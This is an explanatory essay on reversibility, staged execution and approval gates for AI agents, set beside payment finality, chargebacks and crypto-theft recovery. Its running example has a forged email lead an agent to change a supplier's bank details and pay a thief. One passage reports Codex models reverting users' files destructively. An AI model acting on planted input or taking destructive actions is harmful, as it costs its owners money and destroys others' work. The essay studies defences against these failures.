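# Undo windows and staged execution for AI agents, compared with approval gates and with payment systems

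## What it means for an action to be final, reversible or gated

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, such as a shell, a database or a payment service, over many steps. It can delete the wrong folder, write to the wrong customer or pay the wrong account. One remedy is to check each action before it runs. The alternative is to set up the agent's environment so that people can hold back or undo a wrong action after the agent has chosen it. Designers of payment systems have faced a similar choice for much longer, since they have to decide how soon a transfer becomes final and who, if anyone, may take the money back until then.

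### How an agent acts

The language model inside an agent produces only text, and ordinary software around it handles everything else. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model the user's instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which may request another call. The cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a closing message and ends it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, put typical runs at minutes to hours and observe that, in current designs, the user hands over the task at the start and regains control only when the run finishes or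 fails.

Because the model can only request actions, a developer can always add a check before the software carries one out. The loop also carries errors forward, because whatever a tool returns, true or false, becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next request. A forged document at step 3 can therefore affect a payment at step 40. Protection applies to each tool separately. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the machine, but Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

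### An invoice for $18,400

Suppose a wholesaler lets an agent handle its supplier invoices. A thief forges an email from a regular supplier, giving new bank details and asking for a list of open invoices. The agent changes the account number in the supplier's record and replies with the list. Two days later a genuine invoice for $18,400 falls due, and the agent pays it into the thief's account. The supplier exists, the goods arrived and the amount is correct, but the account number is wrong.

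Before the payment call runs, the payment is only a request inside the agent's software, and a gate can stop it. A *gate* is a check, by a person or a program, that an action must pass before it runs. Here, a clerk could ring the supplier on a known number, or a rule could block payments to any account less than thirty days old. After the call runs, the payment may sit in a queue at the company or its bank, where someone can cancel it until it leaves. Once it has settled, the thief's bank has the money and the wholesaler has to ask other people to return it.

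*Finality* is the point after which nobody can revoke a payment or other action under the rules of the system it runs on. It depends on those rules, not on whether the money can be recovered in practice. An honest supplier who receives a final payment by mistake can still send the money back. If a thief empties the account within the hour, there is nothing left to recover even if the payment is revocable, and the rules determine which bank or customer bears the loss. Finality can also come long after settlement. With a card payment, the merchant already has the money when the cardholder's bank takes it back through a chargeback. The *undo window* is the period during which somebody can still cancel or reverse the action. It may last minutes or months, depending on the payment system, and it helps the wholesaler only if somebody notices the false account number before it closes.

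Under *staged execution*, the software holds the agent's actions in draft and releases them together after review. The actions take real effect at this release, called the *commit*. If the new bank details and the payment both wait in draft until Friday, the reviewer sees the changed account number and, right below it, the $18,400 payment to that account. If a gate shows the reviewer the same two actions separately, two days apart, each looks like a routine bookkeeping entry. Staging can also delay the agent's later steps. The model needs some result from each action to continue its loop, but a payment in draft cannot return a receipt, so any step that depends on the receipt has to wait too.

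*Compensation* is a further action that makes up for an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a system that checks, before an agent's tool calls run, for ways to reverse them, traces compensation in agents to the saga pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. The designer breaks a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating step. If the job fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. Compensation would be easy if the agent had paid the right supplier twice, because the supplier could credit the extra payment to the next invoice. But a refund requires the recipient to cooperate, which a thief would not do.

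A *reversible action*, in the strict sense, is one after which someone can restore the earlier state in full, with nothing disclosed to outsiders in between. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: a complete record of the prior state exists, the person undoing the action already has the power to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The edit to the supplier's record meets all three at first, provided the accounting system keeps the old number. The payment does not, because someone else now has the money. Disclosing the list of open invoices does not either, because the thief has already seen it.

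The borders between these categories are partly a matter of choice. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into those that leave the outside world unchanged (such as reading a file), reversible ones, compensable ones and irreversible ones. They count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction, and a settled payment as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their strictest class, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. The stricter classification is plainly better for the wholesaler, but it seems excessive for a note that gives a customer the wrong meeting time. The same email tool handles both cases, so a single label for the tool will be wrong for some of its uses.

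### Three senses of "undo"

"Undo" can mean restoring the agent's memory, restoring a system that the agent's owner controls, or reversing an effect on outsiders. A product that "supports rollback" may do only one of these.

The agent's working memory is the text that the software sends to the model on each pass. As Zhai and colleagues point out, the software can always cut that text back to an earlier step. Doing so does not reverse a payment, and an agent with no record of having paid an invoice may pay it again. Failing to erase longer-lived notes can also cause harm. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information from one session to the next, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a false memory can take effect long after the attacker has gone. If the wholesaler corrects the supplier's record but leaves the thief's account number in the agent's notes, the agent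 may send the next payment to the thief as well.

Owners can return their own files, databases and settings to a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the system's state. Whether to return the agent's memory to that point too is a separate decision. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that can request a return to an earlier state when its approach is failing, and that keeps a lesson about what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, then adds information from the earlier attempts. In the invoice case, an agent sent back to Monday morning with no memory of the fraud would open the same email and act on it again.

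Neither kind of restoration gets the money back from the thief. If the wholesaler restores its accounting database to the day before the payment, its bank balance is still $18,400 lower, and its books are now wrong because they omit the payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines rollback as a return to a checkpoint plus compensation, where available, for every operation that has already committed. Such compensation is often unavailable. Across 435 works, Ding and colleagues found more effort on how agents accumulate and retrieve information than on how to govern or recover it.

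### Training the agent, or changing its surroundings

Earlier AI research on irreversible actions mostly tried to change the agent. It developed within reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a numerical reward, and dealt with *side effects*, meaning damage that the reward does not account for. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, trace this work to proposals from 2016 and 2017 to penalise irreversible or large changes to the environment. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, objected that testing only whether the agent can still return to a reference state gives the same result for a small irreversible loss as for a large one. Their penalty compares how reachable a range of states is now with how reachable those states would be from a baseline, such as the state that would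 have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. In the form that Overman and Bayati give, the agent maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / SCALE(s)

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s. Each Qᵢ is the best long-run score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i, a₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and SCALE(s) keeps the units comparable. The penalty is small if an action leaves the agent about as able to pursue the auxiliary goals as a₀ would. In small grid-based test worlds, agents avoided side effects that nobody had specified while still earning their main reward, even with randomly chosen auxiliary goals.

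An office is a larger environment than a grid world. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a test environment for this research, describes side effects as a large, unsolved problem and concludes that both penalties need more work before use in large, changing environments. Overman and Bayati have since applied the idea to language-model agents. They replace the Q-values, which are hard to compute, with scores from overseers such as smaller models, and raise or lower λ after each observed loss. Their method chooses among the actions the agent proposes while it runs, without changing the agent's training.

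A more basic problem with penalizing irreversibility is that a measure of lost options scores paying the thief and paying the supplier much the same, because both transfers put $18,400 beyond the wholesaler's reach. Krakovna and colleagues noted that simpler reversibility criteria suit tasks that do not require irreversible actions, but paying bills requires them every day.

Developers now pursue the same aim through written guidance and targeted training. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told them to minimise irreversible side effects and prefer steps that are easy to reverse, such as archiving old emails instead of deleting them. OpenAI announced a reorganised version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*,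 judged it similar in philosophy and practice. In the guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic says it does not want them to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes such training. Codex models had attempted destructive actions more often when they came across edits that a user had made during the run. The destructive action was itself a kind of undo, because reverting a file wiped out somebody else's work. OpenAI therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits in place. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra later reported that the model was significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions.

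Training of this kind changes how often an agent does the wrong thing, but not what anyone can do about it afterwards. Zhai and colleagues state this as a proposition. Once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants, no better planner, prompt or model can avoid the cost of compensation. If the action was irreversible, nothing can fully satisfy the user. The proof follows directly from their definitions, so it is more a clarification than a new finding. In practice, though, only a change to the tools can lower those costs, such as adding a way to cancel or moving irreversible steps to the end of the job.

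Their *reversibility ratio*, a rough measure, is the share of an agent's tools that either leave the outside world unchanged or have effects that can be exactly reversed. If the wholesaler's agent can read email, look up invoices, edit supplier records, send email and pay, the ratio is 3/5. Replacing the payment tool with one that only creates a deletable draft raises the ratio to 4/5 without changing the model or its training. The ratio doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool, so it cannot predict how many irreversible actions a run will contain.

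### The question and five answers

When an agent can pay, delete, send and publish, should its owner rely on checks before an action, the ability to undo it afterwards, or a mix that depends on the action?

Some people value final payments because a seller who knows that nobody can take the money back can ship the goods at once, even to a stranger. Others value reversible payments because people pay strangers more readily when they can recover their money after fraud or error.

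Some people who design and oversee agents would check every action before it runs, as in banks' four-eyes control, where one person prepares a transaction and another must approve it. Others would build undo into the agent's environment, as the GoEX runtime does, because they expect reviewers to miss mistakes that could be reversed later. A third group would check only actions that cannot be undone. Waghmare and Sufi's gate requires approval by default, except for calls that are read-only or exactly restorable, and *POLAR* rejects calls that fall below a reversibility threshold.

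Much of the disagreement is about facts: how often checks fail, how often undo works when someone needs it, whether anyone notices a mistake in time, and who pays to reverse it.

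## The case for final payments

The economic case for final payments is mainly that they stop losses from spreading, because people who receive money soon pass it on. A supplier that receives $18,400 from the wholesaler spends it on wages and its own suppliers, who do the same. If the wholesaler could take the payment back a month later, the supplier would have to replace money it had already spent, and might try to take money back from people it had paid.

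### When a debt ends

Kahn and Roberds (2002), two economists writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, begin with people who pay their debts by transferring debts that others owe them. Suppose a baker owes a miller $1,000 and the miller owes a farmer the same amount. If debts cannot be transferred, the farmer must wait for the miller to pay, and the miller must wait for the baker. If the baker defaults, the miller may default too.

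The miller can shorten the chain by giving the farmer the baker's written promise to pay, so that the farmer collects from the baker directly. In a formal model, Kahn and Roberds (2001) show that such transferable debt has advantages over simple chains of credit. But the handover helps the miller only if everyone knows whether it ends the miller's own debt. If that debt lasts until the baker pays, the farmer can still collect from the miller if the baker defaults, so the miller has to keep $1,000 in reserve. If the debt ends at the handover, the farmer bears any loss, but can refuse the promise beforehand or accept it only at a discount.

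A finality rule determines which of these happens by specifying how the transfer of one claim extinguishes another. This limits the opportunities for default along the chain and determines who bears the remaining risk. Kahn and Roberds credit such rules with helping to establish negotiability, the principle that lets a promise to pay circulate among strangers almost like cash, and with making trade much more efficient. In a bank transfer, the supplier likewise gives up a claim on the wholesaler and gets a claim on a bank.

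The argument shows that every payment system needs some moment at which the debt ends, and that a later moment exposes more people to someone else's default or mistake. It doesn't imply that every payment should be final immediately. Kahn and Roberds describe a trade-off between the benefits of finality and the cost of mistaken or fraudulent transfers, and they note that different systems balance the two differently. Cheque payments, for example, are only tentatively final, and the risk often falls on a single party.

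### Gross and net settlement

Banks have this problem with one another on a larger scale. Under *real-time gross settlement*, each payment moves separately and in full between the banks' accounts at the central bank and is final when it moves. Under *netting*, the banks add up what they owe one another and pay only the differences. Suppose that in one day Bank A sends $100 million to Bank B, B sends $90 million to Bank C, and C sends $95 million to A.

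| Bank | Sends ($m) | Receives ($m) | Net position ($m) | Net position if A fails and the system deletes A's payments ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95 | −5 | none |
| B | 90 | 100 | +10 | −90 |
| C | 95 | 90 | −5 | +90 |

Gross settlement moves $285 million to do what netting does with $10 million. But under netting, if A fails in the afternoon and the system removes A's payments from the calculation, B owes $90 million instead of receiving $10 million. B's customers may already have spent the money. Under gross settlement, A's failure blocks its later payments but doesn't affect those B has already received.

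The United States has both designs. In *Market Power and Financial Risk in U.S. Payments Systems*, Macey describes the Federal Reserve's Fedwire as a gross system in which each transfer is irrevocable when made. Transfers average around $4 million or $5 million. CHIPS, owned by large commercial banks, nets its members' payments, which exposes each member to the risk that another won't pay. Since 2001, it has reduced that risk by requiring banks to deposit money beforehand and releasing a payment only when the sender's balance or an offsetting payment covers it.

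Fedwire's kind of finality is expensive because banks need enough money on hand to cover every payment, not just the difference between what they owe and what they are owed. Kahn and Roberds weigh this cost against netting's effect on banks' behaviour in an earlier paper, *Payment system settlement and bank incentives*. A bank that can default on its net debt keeps the winnings if its risky investments succeed, but leaves part of the loss to the other banks if those investments fail. They find that netting would be the better design without this distortion, even though the best version might include some chance of default. Fedwire reduces the cost of finality by letting banks overdraw their accounts during the day, as Macey explains. The central bank therefore takes on some of the credit risk that gross settlement removes from the banks.

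### Herstatt, and the laws against unwinding

On 26 June 1974 German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on foreign exchange. The German payment system had finished for the day, but it was still morning in New York. Several banks had already made irrevocable payments in Deutsche marks to Herstatt and were expecting dollars in New York that afternoon. Herstatt's correspondent bank in New York stopped all payments from Herstatt's account, so a failed bank now owed them the whole amount. *Herstatt risk* now means the danger that one half of an exchange becomes final before the other.

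Herstatt's failure supports finality even though the banks would have liked their marks back, because returning them would only have moved the loss to Herstatt's other creditors, including anyone it had paid with those marks. Banks instead linked the two payments in each currency trade. CLS, a settlement bank that opened in 2002, completes both payments or neither, and both are final.

Bankruptcy courts could also undo payments. In some countries, a "zero-hour rule" dated a bankruptcy from the midnight before the court's order, so a liquidator could cancel payments the company had made that morning. For banks that net their payments, this could have the effect shown in the last column of the table. The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 ended the practice for the payment systems it covers. Transfer orders that enter such a system before insolvency proceedings open stay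 binding, and the proceedings cannot change members' rights retroactively. US law achieves a similar result in several ways, including through a 1991 statute that protects netting contracts between financial institutions.

### The last moment to cancel

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, governs most US wires between businesses. Under it, the sender's right to cancel depends on whether a bank has *accepted* the order. The wholesaler's bank accepts by sending the payment on, and the wholesaler can cancel if its notice gives the bank a reasonable chance to act before then. On Fedwire, the recipient's bank accepts at the latest when it receives the money. Once it has accepted, cancellation needs its agreement, and even then the law allows it only if the order was unauthorised or if the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid too much or paid someone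 with no right to the money.

Acceptance by the recipient's bank also discharges the debt that the wire was meant to pay. The supplier is therefore safe as soon as the wholesaler can no longer cancel, as Kahn and Roberds's argument requires. When the money goes to a thief, the wholesaler also can't cancel, but it still owes the real supplier $18,400.

Older payment methods often left some time before this point. A wire ordered on Friday evening might sit at the bank until Monday, and batch transfers between ordinary accounts wait for the next processing run. Instant payment systems removed most of that wait. Britain's Faster Payments opened in 2008, and the US systems RTP and FedNow followed in 2017 and 2023. They run day and night and typically make a payment final within seconds. EU law now limits instant transfers in euros to ten seconds. The sender can still ask for the money back, but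 the recipient's bank generally does not have to return it. Some countries let banks delay suspicious transfers, but otherwise a company whose agent pays this way has to catch a wrong account number before the payment call runs, or have its own software hold the payment for a while.

### What the recipient gains

Suppose a stranger orders $18,400 worth of coffee machines from the wholesaler. If the payment is final, the wholesaler can ship the machines as soon as the money arrives, without checking the buyer's credit or setting money aside in case the payment is reversed. If the buyer can revoke the payment for sixty days, the wholesaler is in effect giving a stranger a sixty-day loan, and it will charge for that, wait to ship, or turn the order down. Escrow would protect both sides, but it adds a third party and a delay.

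Sellers do pay more to accept reversible payments. In *Finality does not exist in payments*, an essay from his newsletter on financial infrastructure, Patrick McKenzie observes that Fedwire and American Express compete for some of the same transactions. American Express charges more as the amount grows, and its payments are openly reversible through chargebacks. Fedwire's price hardly changes with the amount, and its transfers carry a strong presumption of finality. Reversibility is surely only one reason for the gap in price, but sellers of expensive goods will notice it.

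Final payments also suit software. An agent that sells goods could release them as soon as a payment settles, without judging whether the buyer is honest. The buyer, however, carries the risk that the goods never arrive.

### Blockchains, and the Binance theft

Public blockchains take the idea further by removing the operator who could make an exception. In Bitcoin, many computers keep copies of one ledger, and some of them compete to add a batch of payments, called a block, about every ten minutes. To undo a payment, an attacker has to build a rival ledger that leaves it out and overtake the main one. "Bitcoin: A Peer-to-Peer Electronic Cash System", the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, calculates that an attacker with a tenth of the network's computing power has about a 0.02% chance of doing so after six blocks, or roughly an hour. Supporters value this because no bank or official has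 to approve a payment and none can cancel it. Merchants can accept money from anyone in the world on those terms, but so can thieves.

On 29 October 2026 thieves took more than $6 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that they emptied its internet-connected wallets on ten blockchains, taking most of the money in about 20 minutes. Some of the loot could be frozen because it was in *stablecoins*, tokens that a company issues and promises to keep at one dollar each. The issuers can block any wallet that holds their tokens. Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) cites Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, as saying that the two companies blocked $2.4 billion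 within roughly the first hour.

Neither bitcoin nor ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, has an issuer. The thieves still held 18,270 bitcoin and more than 420,000 ether, together worth about $2.4 billion, and had strong reason to convert more. By 7 November the tracing firm Elliptic had followed about $175 million into some 2,300 bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026).

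One network, Arbitrum, did move stolen money without the thieves' consent. Arbitrum processes transactions on top of Ethereum, and its constitution gives emergency powers to a twelve-member Security Council. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), an AI-written news report, describes the procedure. Nine members signed, which was enough to temporarily replace the software that relays transactions into Arbitrum. The council then issued two transactions from the hackers' address without its private key, transferring 8,425 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens to a holding address. *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) values the transferred funds at $30 million, or about half a percent of the theft.

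This rescue was also bad news for people who chose blockchains for their finality, because if nine people can move a thief's tokens without the key, they can move anyone's. The council had already used the power in April 2026, against someone who had exploited another project, KelpDAO. Arbitrum is not unusual. Basis Desk cites a count by the monitoring site L2BEAT, which found that 79 of 83 comparable networks give users no time to withdraw before a software change takes effect. Freezes by issuers can also affect bystanders. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, reports that some of the wallets the issuers targeted did not belong to the hackers, and warns that tainted funds could put other people's stablecoins at risk. A seller who ships goods in exchange for stablecoins is therefore less certain of keeping the payment than the blockchain's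 rules suggest.

### Can a court always take the money back?

McKenzie says true finality does not exist. He treats finality as a probability that depends on the payment system, the facts of the transaction, the relationship between the parties and the law. He considers wires more final than card payments, but says "the world would break" if they were completely final, because banks and governments make mistakes too large to leave uncorrected.

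McKenzie's best evidence is a routine called "hold harmless". An operations employee at the sending bank calls a counterpart at the receiving bank and admits the error, and the two agree within minutes to void the transfer. The sending bank then signs a short document promising to cover the other bank's losses if anyone later challenges the reversal. Article 4A similarly makes a sender who gets an accepted order cancelled liable for the receiving bank's resulting losses. McKenzie guesses, without giving data, that banks reverse around $4.5 billion this way every few days. The routine itself is plausible because both banks expect to need the favour again.

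It works because both sides are honest and the money is still there. In the invoice fraud, the thief's bank may be willing to help but find the account empty. McKenzie himself says the risk of unintended finality rises when a wire crosses a border, because banks don't all trust one another equally.

In his bitcoin example, someone stole about $70 million in bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016, and in 2022 the US government took much of it back, by then worth billions. Investigators found the private keys in a suspect's online storage account, and the government used them to make a new transaction, leaving the 2016 one in place. A court can enforce an order against a person, or a company that controls an asset, but if it can find neither, its order does not move the coins.

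McKenzie is therefore right about recovery, but that does not refute the economists, who are writing about the payment system's rules. The European directive is consistent with both positions. Its preamble preserves claims for restitution after fraud or technical error, as long as they do not revoke the transfer inside the system or unwind the netting. The victim may sue whoever ended up with the money without changing any other bank's position.

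Freezing or seizing cryptocurrency does not by itself return money to fraud victims. *US Has Restrained $938M in Scam Crypto* (Stone, 2026) reports that a US Justice Department task force has frozen $938.5 million, and that Americans reported $11.4 billion in cryptocurrency fraud losses for 2025 alone. The two figures cover different periods and cases, so their ratio is not a recovery rate. The frozen money cannot go back to victims without a forfeiture case. In Britain, the government holds 61,245 seized bitcoin, worth about $5 billion, and the victims of the fraud behind them are still in court. A ruling in October 2026 decided only that Chinese law governs their rights, according to *The UK Government Holds 61,245 Seized Bitcoin* (Daodu, 2026).

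The Binance case is a harder test, and it is still unfolding. In November the exchange won an order from an Abu Dhabi court requiring companies that hold the stolen tokens to keep them frozen. The order covers 18 companies, including Circle, according to Unchained's *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions Frozen* (2026). Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reports that on 1 December a judge approved a six-week deadline for handing over the assets and allowed Binance to seek enforcement in Singapore. By then Binance had recovered or frozen about $2.86 billion. But Elliptic had already counted about $2.83 billion (44% of $6.43 billion) as frozen or seized by 5 November. The two counts may differ in method, but they suggest that issuers and the Arbitrum council stopped nearly all of the $2.86 billion in the first week, and that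 the court's main role has been to decide who gets it.

*Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) describes how Binance is pursuing the bitcoin with court orders and notices sent by Bitcoin transaction. Such orders may discourage exchanges from cashing the coins, but they cannot freeze the coins where they are. The coins are also getting harder to trace. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that by 22 November the thieves had sent $149 million in bitcoin through coinjoins, which combine many people's payments to hide who paid whom. If investigators eventually find the keys, as they did with Bitfinex, McKenzie will have another example. But that could take years, and a company that needs the money this month cannot count on it.

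An honest seller paid by bank wire has little to fear from any of this. A wire can be cancelled only if it was mistaken or unauthorized, so a buyer who merely regrets a purchase can't cancel it. New York courts even let a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt that is due, provided the creditor did not know of the mistake or cause it, a rule tested by Citibank's accidental payment to Revlon's lenders in 2020. So the seller can ship the coffee machines even if McKenzie is right. The buyer, however, gives up the power that a credit card offers to reverse a payment by complaining to their own bank.

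## The case for payments that can be reversed

The case for reversible payments is that people will buy from strangers if they can correct a bad payment once they know the facts. Suppose a café owner orders a $900 espresso machine online from a wholesaler she has never heard of. If she pays by wire, she has to decide whether the company will deliver before she sends the money. No check she makes that day can settle this, because the machine hasn't shipped yet. If she pays by card, she can wait and ask her bank for the money back if nothing comes.

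### A card payment from purchase to arbitration

Two banks take part in a card payment. The *issuer* is the bank that gave the café owner her card, and the *acquirer* handles card payments for the wholesaler. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects them. Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) describes the first step, *authorisation*. The acquirer sends the purchase to the network, which checks the card's security features and asks the issuer to approve the purchase. The issuer answers within seconds. No money has moved between the banks yet, but the issuer has put a *hold* on $900 of the café owner's credit, so she cannot spend it elsewhere.

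The hold works like staged execution for a single payment. If the machine is out of stock, the wholesaler can cancel the order and nobody needs a refund. First Data (2016), a payment processor, told merchants to release such holds within 24 hours of cancelling. Its notice also limited how long an approval protects a merchant from a chargeback, to 30 days for a *preauthorisation*, which may cover an estimated amount such as a hotel bill, and seven days for a final amount. Those figures are ten years old, but Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) still separate preauthorisations from final authorisations and include a protection period.

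*Clearing* comes next, usually within a day. The acquirer sends the details of the sale through the network, and the issuer adds them to the café owner's statement. In *settlement*, the issuer pays the acquirer, which takes its fees and pays the wholesaler the rest. The issuer covers the purchase with its own money until the café owner repays it by paying her card bill.

Suppose the café owner's machine never arrives. In the April 2024 edition of its rules, Visa (2024) sorts disputes into fraud, authorisation failures, processing errors and consumer disputes, which include missing, defective and counterfeit goods. Visa reminds banks in its answers to common questions that cardholders normally have to try to settle with the merchant first. Only the bank that issued the card can open a dispute, so the café owner has to convince her own bank, which must review her claim before passing it on.

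The issuer has 120 days from the date the network processed a payment to dispute it for fraud. For undelivered goods, it has 120 days from the last date the buyer expected them, but no more than 540 days from processing, according to Visa's 2021 notice *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*.

| Stage | Time limit | Who is out of pocket afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer opens the dispute | 120 days from expected delivery, and at most 540 from processing | The wholesaler, or the acquirer if the wholesaler cannot pay |
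| The acquirer answers with the wholesaler's evidence | 30 days | The issuer, or the café owner if the issuer charges her again |
| The issuer contests the answer (*pre-arbitration*) | 30 days | No change |
| The acquirer gives in or refuses | 30 days | The wholesaler if the acquirer gives in, otherwise no change |
| The issuer asks Visa to decide (*arbitration*) | 10 days | Whoever loses |

The $900 therefore moves back to the issuer when the issuer opens the dispute, and returns to the acquirer when the acquirer answers. But if the café owner says a thief used her card, Visa leaves the money with the issuer unless the acquirer persuades the issuer to accept the loss at the pre-arbitration stage or, failing that, wins in arbitration. A merchant accused of taking a stolen card can therefore wait months for money that a merchant accused of non-delivery might recover by replying.

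If each bank takes all the time it is allowed, a non-delivery case reaches arbitration 220 days after the expected delivery date, or at most 640 days after the payment. A fraud case takes up to 190 days. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling disputes, lists the same limits for each stage in 2026.

A bank that misses a deadline under Visa's rules loses the case. Mastercard also holds the acquirer liable if it doesn't respond to a pre-arbitration case within 30 days. Once a case is in arbitration, however, ten days without a response sends it to Mastercard for a ruling instead of deciding it automatically, and the loser has 45 days to appeal. According to Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Process*, the loser pays $500 in fees, so arbitration over a $60 purchase makes little sense for either bank.

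### Evidence, and who stands behind the merchant

The café owner needs very little proof to start a fraud dispute. She can deny the purchase through her bank's secure website, and the bank certifies her denial. The wholesaler then has the burden of proof. Visa's rules list the evidence it can use, including proof that someone in her household made the purchase, or that at least three identifiers (such as her login, delivery address and phone number) also appeared in a payment she did not dispute. Her bank must then usually go over the evidence with her and explain why she still disputes the payment. Outside Europe, the bank can instead certify that the name and address do not match hers.

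Sellers of cryptocurrency hand over coins they cannot take back in return for a payment that the buyer can dispute for months. Since October 2024, these sellers have been able to submit the address of the wallet that received the coins.

Merchants bear most of the loss. Adyen, a payment company, tells merchants that it will withdraw the disputed money from their accounts, usually within days of a dispute beginning. Visa's guide for merchants warns that they can lose both the payment and the goods. If the merchant's account is empty, the merchant's bank, called the acquirer, must cover the loss. This guarantee matters most when a merchant is dishonest or bankrupt. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Visa saw a large increase in disputes over goods and services that insolvent merchants had failed to provide. Customers could still recover their money because each merchant had a solvent bank that was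 required to cover the loss.

The guarantee also gives acquirers a reason to choose their merchants carefully. In Europe and much of Asia, Africa and the Middle East, Visa requires them to check each prospective merchant against a shared database of businesses whose earlier contracts ended for cause. The café owner therefore does not need to investigate the wholesaler herself. She relies on her bank, and her bank relies on network rules that make the wholesaler's acquirer answerable for the wholesaler.

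### Why a seller can accept imperfect checks

Authorisation is a gate that checks only a few things. It can stop a card that the issuer has blocked, but it cannot establish whether an espresso machine will arrive or whether it will work. A stricter gate would not help, because these facts do not exist at the time of sale. This seems to be the best argument for reversal, because it would hold even if every check were perfect.

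Stolen cards are different, because a stricter check could catch more of them, but it would also drive away some honest buyers. Suppose the wholesaler's website takes 10,000 orders a year at $100 each, for goods that cost it $70, and 20 of those orders come from thieves. After the chargebacks, the wholesaler has lost $1,400 worth of goods, not counting fees. A stricter identity check might stop all 20 thefts but also drive away one honest buyer in a hundred. The wholesaler would then lose about 100 sales with a margin of $30 each, or $3,000, so it is better off accepting the thefts. If thieves placed 100 of the orders, it would lose $7,000 worth of goods, and the stricter check would be worthwhile.

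Chargebacks leave this decision to the company that gains the sales and bears the losses. If card payments were final, the twenty victims would lose a total of $2,000, while the wholesaler kept its profits and continued to use its weak check. The victims would then have good reason to demand a stricter check or stop using cards.

Visa also uses the rules on reversal to reward better checks. If a thief uses a copy of a chip card at a terminal that cannot read chips, the issuer can charge the payment back. If the terminal read the chip, the issuer generally cannot do so and bears the loss. Online merchants get similar protection from certain fraud disputes when they check the buyer's identity through Visa Secure and the buyer passes. According to *Visa transactions Chargeback reason codes*, a guide from the acquirer Elavon, Visa disputes over counterfeit cards made up only 1.24% of all chargebacks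 in 2024. The liability rule does not fully explain that low share, because chips are also hard to copy, but it did give shops a reason to buy terminals that read them.

Sorting out errors later also costs merchants money beyond the disputed payments themselves. Visa's guide warns merchants that responding to a dispute has internal costs, and *Chargebacks* (Apgar, 2026), a Mastercard-sponsored report, counts both internal and external costs for each chargeback. Merchants' prices have to cover these costs too.

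### US bank debits and reversals

Bank payments offer much weaker reversal because no one fills the acquirer's role. In the United States, most payrolls and many bills go through the *automated clearing house* (ACH), a network that processes payments between bank accounts in batches. An ACH *credit* pushes money to the recipient, while a *debit* pulls it from the payer. When the receiving bank refuses either one, the refusal is called a *return*. For example, if a gym debits a former member, her bank can return the debit, and the gym's bank has to give the money back. A *reversal* is the sender's attempt to undo a mistake.

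If the wholesaler pays a supplier twice by ACH credit, it can send a reversal, which debits the supplier's account for the same amount. Under *Reversals and Enforcement* from Nacha, which writes the network's rules, the reversal must reach the supplier's bank within five banking days of the original settlement. The permitted reasons include a duplicate payment, a wrong recipient, a wrong amount and certain wrong dates. A company cannot use a reversal to recover wages it paid without the money to cover them, because Nacha does not treat a failure to fund payments as an error.

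The supplier's bank is under no obligation to process a reversal and may return it if the account holds too little money, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). The sender can try again, as The Clearing House (2021), which runs payment systems for US banks, confirmed in reply to a question about duplicate payments. But the new reversal must meet the same five-day limit, and the sender must make a reasonable attempt to tell the recipient about it.

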